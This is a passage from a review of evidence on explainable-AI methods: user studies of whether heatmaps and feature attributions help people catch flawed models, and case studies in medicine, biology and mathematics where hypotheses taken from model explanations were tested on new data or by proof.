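| All birds appear against the sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | They highlighted the background |
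| A tenth of the training pictures have the wrong label | A mislabelled picture's heatmap looked much as it did when the label was right |
| Random numbers replace some of the network's weights | Guided backpropagation and similar methods hardly reacted |
| The network receives pictures of a kind it never trained on | Some heatmaps looked normal to the eye |

They then recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% of the participants had some experience of machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated how likely they were to recommend each network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

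Participants clearly rejected three faulty networks: one trained on random labels, one with a randomised last layer and one tested on breeds absent from its training data. They mostly cited wrong breed predictions as their reason and rarely mentioned the heatmaps.

A fourth network had learned to associate each breed with a background, such as pugs with a highway. It presumably got most breeds right, because the test pictures had the same backgrounds, so the flaw was hard to detect from its labels. With plain gradients, its average rating was 2.4, compared with 3.9 for a sound network. With SmoothGrad, the ratings were 2.0 and 3.8. With integrated gradients, the flawed network was rated slightly higher than the sound one (3.1 compared with 2.8).

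Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from attributions. That seems too strong for the background network, since most participants said its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, and ratings were much lower with two of the three methods. But participants could also see the odd backgrounds themselves, and nobody rated the networks without heatmaps, so how much the heatmaps contributed is unknown. The 2022 follow-up with 200 people added a comparison without heatmaps.

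### Clinicians who receive biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest medical trial, and it had the right comparison group. It recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

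Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model for three of those six. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without the model.

| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
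|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have reversed more than half of the loss in accuracy or made it larger, so the trial doesn't show that explanations are useless. But even at the favourable end of the interval in the last row, clinicians who saw explanations were less accurate than they had been alone.

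According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this clue, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, work out that the model was using it as a sign of age, and discount the prediction, all while diagnosing a patient.

Explanations may also add little when a model's advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The second gain was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from looking at the scan again, since the heatmap always came last.

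In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians followed a model's advice 86% of the time on average and relied on it too much when it was wrong. More experienced clinicians followed it more often, though ten people are too few to establish a trend.

### Data scientists who misread their plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists, who build models more often than clinicians do. The researchers gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a set of US census records and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Six worked with a glass-box model and five with SHAP plots of boosted trees. The researchers had built six problems into the exercise and asked a question about each. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

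| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| The data date from 1994, so the model may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| A tenth of the high earners have their age replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education appears twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
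| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |

The first two problems can be found with little or no help from a plot. On the other four, participants succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts, even though the questions pointed them to the right features. The false ages produced a spike in predicted income at 38. One participant noticed the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

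Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Half saw normal plots, and the others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The rearranged plots made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for use or how many voiced suspicions. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model as ready.

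When the researchers asked what the score axis meant, at most 6% of participants described it accurately for any type of plot, and about half showed no understanding of it. Participants read the glass-box plots more accurately than the SHAP plots. Nori and Jenkins, who worked on this study, had also introduced the glass-box software, so an independent replication would be useful. Participants with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

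The study shows that data scientists often misread these tools. It can't show whether they would have found more problems without the tools, because neither part of the study included people who had only the data and the model.

### Choosing between explanations that disagree

An auditor who runs several methods on the same prediction may get several answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees didn't mind if the scores differed in size. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. The researchers turned these concerns into measures, the simplest of which is

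feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If the top five features are A, B, C, D and E under one method and A, B, C, F and G under another, the agreement is 3/5. This value needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which is high when a table has few features. With seven features in total, two random top-five lists would have an average agreement of 0.71.

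The methods disagreed a lot on stricter measures. For a network that sorts news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked large regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad produced almost unrelated rankings of single pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

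Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 participants, from universities and companies, pairs of explanations for a network that imitates COMPAS risk scores, to see how people choose between explanations that disagree. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. Their most common reasons for choosing a method were its theory or publication date (33%), a better match with their intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

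Intuition is a poor guide for choosing between explanations in an audit. If a model relies on race, someone who prefers the more sensible-looking of two explanations will discard the only one that reveals this reliance. One participant, however, treated high scores for age and race as a possible sign of bias in the data.

The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of respondents used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements between explanations. That figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Sometimes two methods disagree because they correctly measure different things, as LIME and SHAP did for the scanner tag. To find out whether a model uses race, an intervention test is better than choosing between plots.

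### Explanations that reassure

Explanations can also make a bad model look better. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts Black men will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. Predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

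The researchers randomly assigned 83 people recruited online to three groups, and each person judged eight candidates. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had made the model. The second also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all of this, plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. The information was accurate, but it didn't reveal what the model used.

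People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importances, which would have exposed it, so the experiment shows the effect of irrelevant detail, not of a faithful attribution. It is still relevant to audits because a company can choose which explanations to publish.

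*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar effect with language models. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that some barely looked at them.

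### Trials in which explanations helped

Some trials have had better results, and one difference is whether people know what to look for. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that people deciding on parole made fairer decisions when charts showed them the model's ethnic bias, measured against an outside standard. But the charts identified the flaw, so people only had to correct for it. This fits the 2022 dog-breed study, where only participants who had been warned and were given TCAV clearly rejected the flawed network.

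Even when people know what kind of problem to look for, their success can depend on which method produced the explanations. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found this in a small study where people used explanations to rank hate-speech detectors by how biased they were.

The 2026 review of medical imaging describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. Counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants weren't medical experts, and greater trust is an advantage only if the model is trustworthy.

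Practice may help people learn what an explanation means. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 people studied a few examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new pictures. One of the classifiers had learned from biased pictures of huskies and wolves. Some participants saw explanations while they studied, some saw none, and some saw uninformative maps that only marked eye-catching areas. Those who saw the uninformative maps predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than those who saw no maps, evidently because they used the maps.

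*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, cites one that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. Because the score combines the two, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from catching errors.

### A glance and an investigation

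Most of these participants had only minutes to examine a handful of cases. By contrast, the researchers who found the source tag on horse pictures or the side markers on X-rays could compare many heatmaps, look up where the images came from, and edit the inputs.

The number of cases matters a great deal when explanations are noisy. Suppose one model in ten is biased, and that heatmaps mark bone in 60% of X-rays for biased models and in 40% for sound ones. A single marked X-ray raises the probability of bias from 10% to only 14%. If the heatmaps mark bone in 60 of 100 X-rays, and the images count as independent evidence, the probability rises above 99%. Unlike a doctor with one patient, an auditor can collect those 100 images before a hospital uses the model.

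The successful investigations don't show how often audits succeed, because researchers rarely publish audits that found nothing. A fair test of explanations would give several teams the same flawed models for a few weeks. All the teams would have the data and could run the models on edited inputs, but only half would have explanations. None of the user studies above made that comparison.

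## Findings in medicine and biology tested on new data

A hypothesis from an explanation can be true even if the explanation is wrong. A heatmap might highlight the blood vessels in an eye only because they stand out, and the vessels might still differ between men and women. Researchers can check by measuring vessels in new patients, without using the model. They need to do this even when an explanation is faithful, because a faithful explanation describes only the model. Researchers' tests on blood, eyes, knees and bacteria vary widely in how much they can establish.

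### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to brain diseases, trained a model called Pleiades on these fragments and on DNA from inside cells. The training data also recorded methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. The company then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, using data from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a diagnosis, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

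Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes a search for the signals the classifier used. The researchers first trained small models, called probes, to predict properties of each fragment from the last layer of Pleiades. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. Since the classifier might not use everything a probe can detect, the researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to score each feature's contribution to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

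The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's disease. But fragment length could plausibly reflect disease too. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, and the DNA around one spool, together with its connecting piece, is typically 167 base pairs long. If a disease changes how cells pack their DNA or how they die, it may also change fragment lengths.

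To test the idea without Pleiades, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate features. The researchers selected features on 100 random resamples of the training patients and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90. They fitted a logistic regression to these 11 and tested it on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA. They did the same with measures of methylation and with estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

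| Features | AUC in the 25 outside people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The data are compatible with an AUC of 0.56, which would be nearly useless, and with one of 0.95, which would be excellent. Interval widths shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the AUC to within 0.05 either way would take roughly 380 people. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap, so the test doesn't establish that length is the better marker. An interval for the difference between the two AUCs would be more informative, because both classifiers were tested on the same 25 people. Goodfire also tested two other combinations of features on these people, and the highest of several scores is usually high partly by chance.

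A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem of confounding. If clinic staff left the patients' blood standing longer than the controls', and standing changed the fragments, length would predict the diagnosis without having anything to do with the disease. Goodfire acknowledges that it can't yet distinguish an effect of handling from an effect of the disease. As a precaution, it ranked the measurements within each person, so that a batch with longer fragments throughout would look like any other. The OPTIMA group is another safeguard, since it differed in age and in how doctors made the diagnosis. But OPTIMA is also an Oxford project, and the two studies may have used some of the same practices.

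The fragment classifier did no better than chance on patients with Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier detects Alzheimer's disease specifically, not the loss of brain cells in general. A quirk in how the Alzheimer's studies handled their samples would give the same result if the Parkinson's study didn't share it.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the finding. Its web page *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* presents Prima Mente as a customer and offers the same service to others. Goodfire says that the markers are undergoing experimental validation and that tests in larger groups are under way. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is also following people over time, using blood samples and brain tissue.

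An Alzheimer's test based on the length of DNA fragments would compete with existing blood tests. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first of these in May 2025 and had cleared four by September 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). The first measures the ratio of two proteins associated with the disease. A larger study of DNA fragments would therefore be most useful if it also measured these proteins, to see whether fragment length adds any information.

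### Differences between male and female eyes

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which eye doctors normally can't do. One network trained on about 1.8 million images reached an AUC of 0.97. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out what such networks use in the images. They took ideas from the explanations and tested them with ordinary statistics.

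They trained an image network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes from a public collection and Vancouver General Hospital, keeping part of each set for testing. Its AUC was 0.66 on the held-out public images and 0.73 on those from Vancouver. Heatmaps mostly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The heatmap method builds on guided backpropagation, whose pictures hardly change when a network's weights are random, so the heatmaps alone would have been weak evidence. They also couldn't show which features of the vessels mattered.

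A second method, which altered a photograph step by step to raise the network's output for "male" or "female", gave better clues. Versions altered toward "male" gained thick, tube-like structures that resembled blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. The researchers used these observations to write 14 hypotheses, each predicting which sex would have the higher value for one measurement, such as "male eyes have more vessel branches".

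They tested all 14 on 100 new images and retested nine of them on another 400. The effect size in the table is the difference between the male and female averages, divided by the typical spread among eyes of the same sex. A negative value means the difference was in the opposite direction from the hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the sexes were the same, adjusted for the number of tests.

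| Measurement | Effect in 100 images | Effect in 400 new images | Adjusted p-value in the new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Number of vessel junctions and end points | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
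| Vessel coverage, whole image | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |
| Size of the vessel-free zone at the centre | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.416 |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | −0.05 | 0.404 |
| Darkness of the area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |

Five differences held up at the usual threshold of 0.05. Every effect shrank, and the other four almost or entirely disappeared or no longer met the threshold. Some shrinkage is normal after a small first test, because researchers carry forward the differences that happen to look large. The drop for vessel branches, from 1.07 to 0.27, is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, so the two sets of images may have differed in some other way. If Delavari and colleagues had stopped after the first test, they would have reported four false or doubtful findings and greatly overstated the rest.

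The surviving differences are small. With an effect size of 0.27, a randomly chosen male eye has more branches than a randomly chosen female eye about 58% of the time. Three of the five findings concern the number and length of the vessels, which are closely related, so the five are not all separate discoveries.

The statistics also leave some room for doubt. The published p-values correspond to one-sided tests, which are legitimate because each hypothesis stated a direction, but two-sided tests would have doubled the p-values and left three of the five below 0.05. The 500 images came from only 367 patients, so some patients contributed both eyes. A standard test treats two eyes of one person as independent, which makes p-values too small. The p-values for vessel length and coverage of the upper quarter were close enough to the threshold for this to matter.

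Finally, the researchers taught the differences to 26 eye doctors and 31 people without medical experience. Participants saw pairs of eyes, one male and one female, and had to pick the male one. The doctors improved from 52% to 66% after about 15 minutes of training, and the others did equally well. This is close to the network's performance, since its AUC of 0.73 means it would rank 73% of such pairs correctly. But the training also included 50 practice pairs with the right answers, and participants may have learned partly from these. No group received the practice without the descriptions, so we can't tell how much the descriptions contributed.

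A network with an AUC of 0.97 must be using much more than these five differences. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a 2026 paper on the same task, still calls the features behind such predictions elusive. The Vancouver group has since turned to a question with more medical value: whether an eye disease caused by diabetes looks different in men and women. For *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) matched the 2,967 images for age, ethnicity and disease severity, so that the network could not use those to tell the sexes apart.

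### Controlling false discoveries

Delavari and colleagues criticize an earlier study of male and female eyes for comparing about 40 measurements on a single dataset without correcting for multiple comparisons. If none of 40 tested differences were real, about two would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Explanations of models increase this risk because they can suggest hundreds of relationships at once. A language model extracted 601 relationships from models of stroke patients, and only 11% held in later patients.

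The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among everything that researchers report as a finding:

FDR = E[ false discoveries / all discoveries ]

Delavari and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

adjusted p = p × m / rank

Vessel coverage of the upper quarter had the fifth-smallest of nine p-values, about 0.027. Its adjusted value is 0.027 × 9 / 5, or just under 0.05. Accepting every result with an adjusted value below 0.05 keeps the expected share of false findings at or below 5%, under certain assumptions about how the tests are related. A stricter method, which limits the chance of even one false finding, would multiply the p-value by nine and give 0.24.

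The procedure needs a valid p-value for each hypothesis, and there is no standard way to get one from the inside of a neural network. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Diamond, a method that avoids this problem. Diamond searches for interactions between pairs of features, meaning joint effects that can't be written as a sum of separate effects. For example, x₁x₂ is an interaction, but log(x₁x₂) is not, because it equals log x₁ + log x₂.

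Diamond relies on decoy features, which statisticians call knockoffs. For each real feature, a program creates a decoy that correlates with the other features in the same way but carries no extra information about the outcome. Researchers then train a model on the real features and decoys together. Any decoy that scores as important is a false alarm, so the number of these decoys indicates how many false alarms to expect among the real features. In the simpler case of single features, if 20 real features and four decoys score above some threshold, about four of the 20 real ones are probably false, which is a false discovery rate of 20%. Researchers can raise the threshold until the estimated rate is low enough.

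This reasoning fails for pairs of features when they are ranked by ordinary interaction scores. These scores tend to be high for any two features that are important by themselves, even if their effects simply add up. Decoys are unimportant by themselves, so pairs that include one score lower than false pairs of real features, and the method underestimates the number of false alarms. Diamond corrects for this by removing the part of each pair's score that comes from the separate features.

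Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested Diamond on ten simulated datasets with known interactions. Each had 30 features, and therefore 435 possible pairs, but only ten of the features mattered. Diamond kept the false discovery rate within the 20% target for every type of model they tried. It did not do so without the correction, and neither did three alternative methods. When the researchers deliberately made poor decoys by shuffling each feature, Diamond still controlled the false discovery rate but found fewer true interactions. Diamond generally overestimates its false discovery rate, so it misses some interactions it could safely report.

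The evidence from real data is mixed. One dataset covered 7,809 stretches of fruit-fly DNA, and the task was to predict which of them switch genes on in the embryo. Biologists already had a list of some confirmed interactions between the proteins involved. The top five pairs from one type of network were all on that list, as were three of the top five from another. Two of the alternative methods had no listed pairs in their top five. This is a fair test because the list existed before the analysis, but the list is incomplete, so pairs missing from it aren't necessarily wrong.

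The researchers had no such list for two medical datasets, and they searched the literature for support after seeing the results. In records of 442 diabetes patients, three types of model indicated an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The studies they cite link both to diabetes, which is weaker than showing that the two interact. In a US health survey of 14,407 people, they found direct support in the literature for three of the top ten interactions that affect the risk of death. They explained others as indirect, with two features connected through a third. The medical literature is so large that a determined reader could probably find similar explanations for many random pairs of features, so searching for random pairs would have been a useful comparison.

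Diamond can't distinguish direct interactions from indirect ones, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues point out. It also controls only errors that arise by chance. If a hospital's scanner tag is really associated with a diagnosis in the data, the tag will score higher than its decoy however carefully one sets the threshold.

Error control is still useful for deciding what to test next. Yang Lu, who led the work, says in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions* that biologists can test perhaps ten interactions out of hundreds or thousands. At a false discovery rate of 20%, they should expect about two of the ten to be false. But the rate applies to the list as a whole and doesn't guarantee that these ten are the most likely to cause disease.

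### Knee pain that standard grades miss

Doctors use X-rays to grade the severity of arthritis in a knee. Among patients with the same grade, Black patients and those with low incomes report more pain on average. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, notes that these patients often don't qualify for knee replacements and more often receive opioid painkillers. Some researchers suspected that the additional pain had causes outside the knee, such as stress.

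Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations* (2021), tested this by training a network to predict how much pain patients reported instead of the grades doctors gave. A network trained on doctors' grades can at best reproduce them, including their omissions, whereas one trained on reported pain could find signs of pain that the grades leave out, if the X-rays contain any.

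The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* gives the details of the design. The images came from a study at several US centres of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. The network learned from 2,877 of them, and the researchers tested it on another 1,295. They measured the gap in pain between groups after accounting for severity, which amounts to fitting the equation

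pain = a + b × group + c × severity

The variable group is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others, and b is the gap between the two groups that severity does not explain. The researchers compared b when severity was the doctors' grade with b when it was the network's prediction.

The racial gap in pain was 9% smaller among patients with the same standard grade and 43% smaller among patients with the same prediction from the network. Pierson and colleagues conclude that much of Black patients' additional pain comes from something in the knee that standard grades don't capture.

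A shortcut could produce the same numbers. A network that could recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, and had learned to predict more pain for Black patients, would shrink the gap without revealing what in the knee causes pain. The network reduced the gap more when its training patients were more diverse. The researchers attribute this to better learning about underserved patients' knees, but a shortcut would also need diverse training data. A more direct test is whether the predictions distinguish more painful from less painful knees among patients of the same race, since recognising race can't help with that.

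The explanation contributed much less for knees than it did for eyes. The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* describes heatmaps of the areas in the knee that might be causing pain. These heatmaps can direct a radiologist's attention to part of the joint, but they don't show what to look for there. The main finding, that the images contain more information about pain than the grades do, comes from the network's predictions and doesn't depend on the heatmaps.

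Following the approach of Delavari and colleagues, researchers could next propose specific measurements in the highlighted areas, such as the width of a gap or the density of the bone, and test on new X-rays whether these predict pain among patients with the same grade. Some of the pain will probably remain unexplained. Kelli Allen, a rheumatology researcher who was not involved in the study, told The Science Writer that no way of scoring X-rays will ever match patients' pain perfectly.

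### A new class of antibiotics

Chemists can test a hypothesis about a molecule more directly, by adding the molecule to bacteria and seeing whether they die. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. They first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see whether each one stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and whether it harmed human cells.

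They trained graph neural networks on the results. These networks represent a molecule as a set of atoms and the bonds between them, and pass information along the bonds before making a prediction. They then applied the networks to more than 12 million compounds they had not tested, looking for ones with high predicted activity against bacteria and low predicted toxicity.

The researchers searched each promising molecule for a small connected part, called a rationale, that would still get a high predicted activity by itself. This gave the chemists reasons for the predictions, which a ranking alone would not have provided. Compounds with the same rationale formed a possible class of antibiotics, so each rationale was a hypothesis that other molecules containing it would also work.

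The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and active ones were more common in the classes that came from rationales. Compounds from one class killed or inhibited two types of bacteria that resist established drugs, including methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA). They also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA skin or thigh infections. A scientist outside the team told Scientific American that the work was an exciting advance for a field that had hardly existed five years earlier.

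These experiments leave little doubt that the compounds act against the bacteria, because the researchers decided which samples and mice received them. The result could be confounded only if the treated and untreated groups also differed in some other way. But the experiments tested whole molecules. To show that the rationale is responsible for the effect, a chemist would have to change only that part of the molecule and see whether the activity disappears.

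Success in mice also comes early in drug development. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, estimate that about 90% of candidates in traditional drug development fail before the end of the first phase of human trials because they are toxic or ineffective. The mouse results therefore support a claim about how the compounds act on bacteria, but they do not yet show that the compounds would cure patients.

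### How much each test can rule out

The tests protect against different errors, and a test can be strong against one and useless against another.

| Test | Chance patterns | Quirks of the original source | Confounders that occur everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients from the same study (knees) | Ruled out if there are enough patients | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Hypotheses fixed in advance and retested on new images from one hospital (eyes) | Ruled out more firmly, because the researchers can't choose the hypothesis to fit the result | Only partly ruled out | Not ruled out |
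| Patients from another study (Alzheimer's disease) | Ruled out if there are enough patients | Ruled out unless both studies share them | Not ruled out |
| Laboratory experiment with untreated controls (antibiotics) | Ruled out if repeated often enough | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The Alzheimer's study tested patients who were more independent of its training data, but only 25 of them. The eye study's retest used 400 images, all from a hospital that had also supplied training images. A large, independent sample would be a better test than either. For example, Goodfire could publish its 11 features and their weights, and another group could apply them unchanged to a few hundred people from other countries.

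Some uses of a finding don't require it to identify a cause of the disease. A blood test can be useful even if fragment length is only a by-product, but a drug that aims to change fragment length would then be pointless.

Researchers can't assign people to have Alzheimer's disease, but they can test experimentally whether sample handling explains Goodfire's finding. They can split each person's blood sample into several tubes and leave some standing for longer than others. If fragment lengths in the 11 features barely change, sample handling is an unlikely explanation. If they change as much as they differ between patients and controls, the finding may be an artefact. The experiment would need only a few dozen volunteers, who wouldn't have to be ill.

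## Findings in mathematics and chess tested by proof and by play

In mathematics and chess, researchers can check an idea from a model without recruiting patients or accounting for how a clinic stored its samples. A proof about knots covers every knot, including those nobody has drawn. Chess has exact rules, and a strong player who has learned something from a program should find better moves.

### Two ways to measure a knot

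A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that don't change when someone moves the loop without cutting it. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for a connection between two kinds of invariant from different branches of mathematics.

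One was the signature, a whole number that mathematicians can calculate from a surface whose edge is the knot. The others came from geometry. The space around most knots has exactly one natural curved geometry, so lengths and volumes in that space are invariants too. Some of these lengths describe a tube around the knot. The tube's surface is a parallelogram when cut open and laid flat. One side, the longitude λ, runs along the knot. The other, the meridian μ, runs once around the tube and usually meets the longitude at a slant, so describing it takes two numbers, its extent a along the longitude and its extent b at right angles to the longitude.

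The researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of held-out knots, compared with a baseline of 25%. It was never wrong by more than 2, which is the smallest possible error because signatures are always even.

### From a dozen measurements to a theorem

To find out which measurements mattered, the researchers averaged the slope of the network's error L with respect to each input xᵢ over all N knots in a dataset, ignoring signs:

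score of i = (1/N) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

The numbers λ, a and b had the highest scores. The attribution method, one of the simplest, bases its scores on slopes, which can mislead. But a second network that received only these three numbers was as accurate as the first, and that result doesn't depend on trusting the scores. It shows that the three numbers contain almost everything the first network could use. That network was wrong for 22% of knots, so *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) goes too far when it describes the result as decisive evidence that almost all the information about the signature lies in the three numbers.

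The mathematicians then thought about what the three numbers might mean together, and defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa / (a² + b²)

If someone leaves a meridian at right angles and walks on the tube until they get back to it, they have travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians. That number is the natural slope, and it is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a knot with λ = 27.72, a = −1.284 and b = 0.514. Its natural slope is −18.6 and its signature is −8, a little less than half as large. Across the data, the signature was roughly half the slope, and a linear model that used only the slope was right 78% of the time, as often as the network.

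The first conjecture was that the gap between the slope and twice the signature, σ, is limited by the volume of the space around the knot:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants that must work for every knot. Several large datasets supported the conjecture. The researchers then tried to break it with about 36,000 unusual knots, made by joining the ends of braids, and some of these knots were counterexamples.

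The proof paper shows how the conjecture fails. Giving q full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by −9q and twice the signature by −8q, apart from a bounded error. The gap between the two grows with q, reaching about 1,000 after 1,000 twists, while the volume stays below a fixed limit, so the conjecture fails for any choice of constants. The datasets that supported it came from a census of small knots and a program that generates random ones. As with scans from a single hospital, more examples from the same sources might never have exposed the problem.

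The theorem that the mathematicians finally proved has an extra factor:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

The injectivity radius, r, is roughly the radius of the largest ball that fits into the tightest place outside the tube without overlapping itself. Heavy twisting makes r small, which allows a larger gap. For most knots r is not very small, and the researchers' calculations suggest c = 0.3 may be enough.

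The proof constructs a surface for each knot, with the knot as its edge. The edge runs around the tube at an angle that matches the natural slope as closely as possible, and the surface's complexity is at most a constant times volume/r³. An older theorem gives the signature from any such surface, and if the surface is simple, the signature must be close to half the slope. The argument doesn't use the network, so it would be just as valid if the attribution had picked the right measurements by luck.

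### The attribution's share of the work

The attribution reduced a dozen measurements to three. The injectivity radius had one of the next-highest scores, so the attribution may also have helped with correcting the conjecture. The mathematicians chose the signature and the measurements, invented the natural slope, stated the conjecture, refuted it, corrected it and proved the corrected version.

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, divides the project into 11 steps and finds that only two used machine learning. Davis argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, since there were only a dozen inputs, a simple formula and millions of examples. The review includes no test of this, but it is plausible for flexible methods such as the support vector machines Davis suggests.

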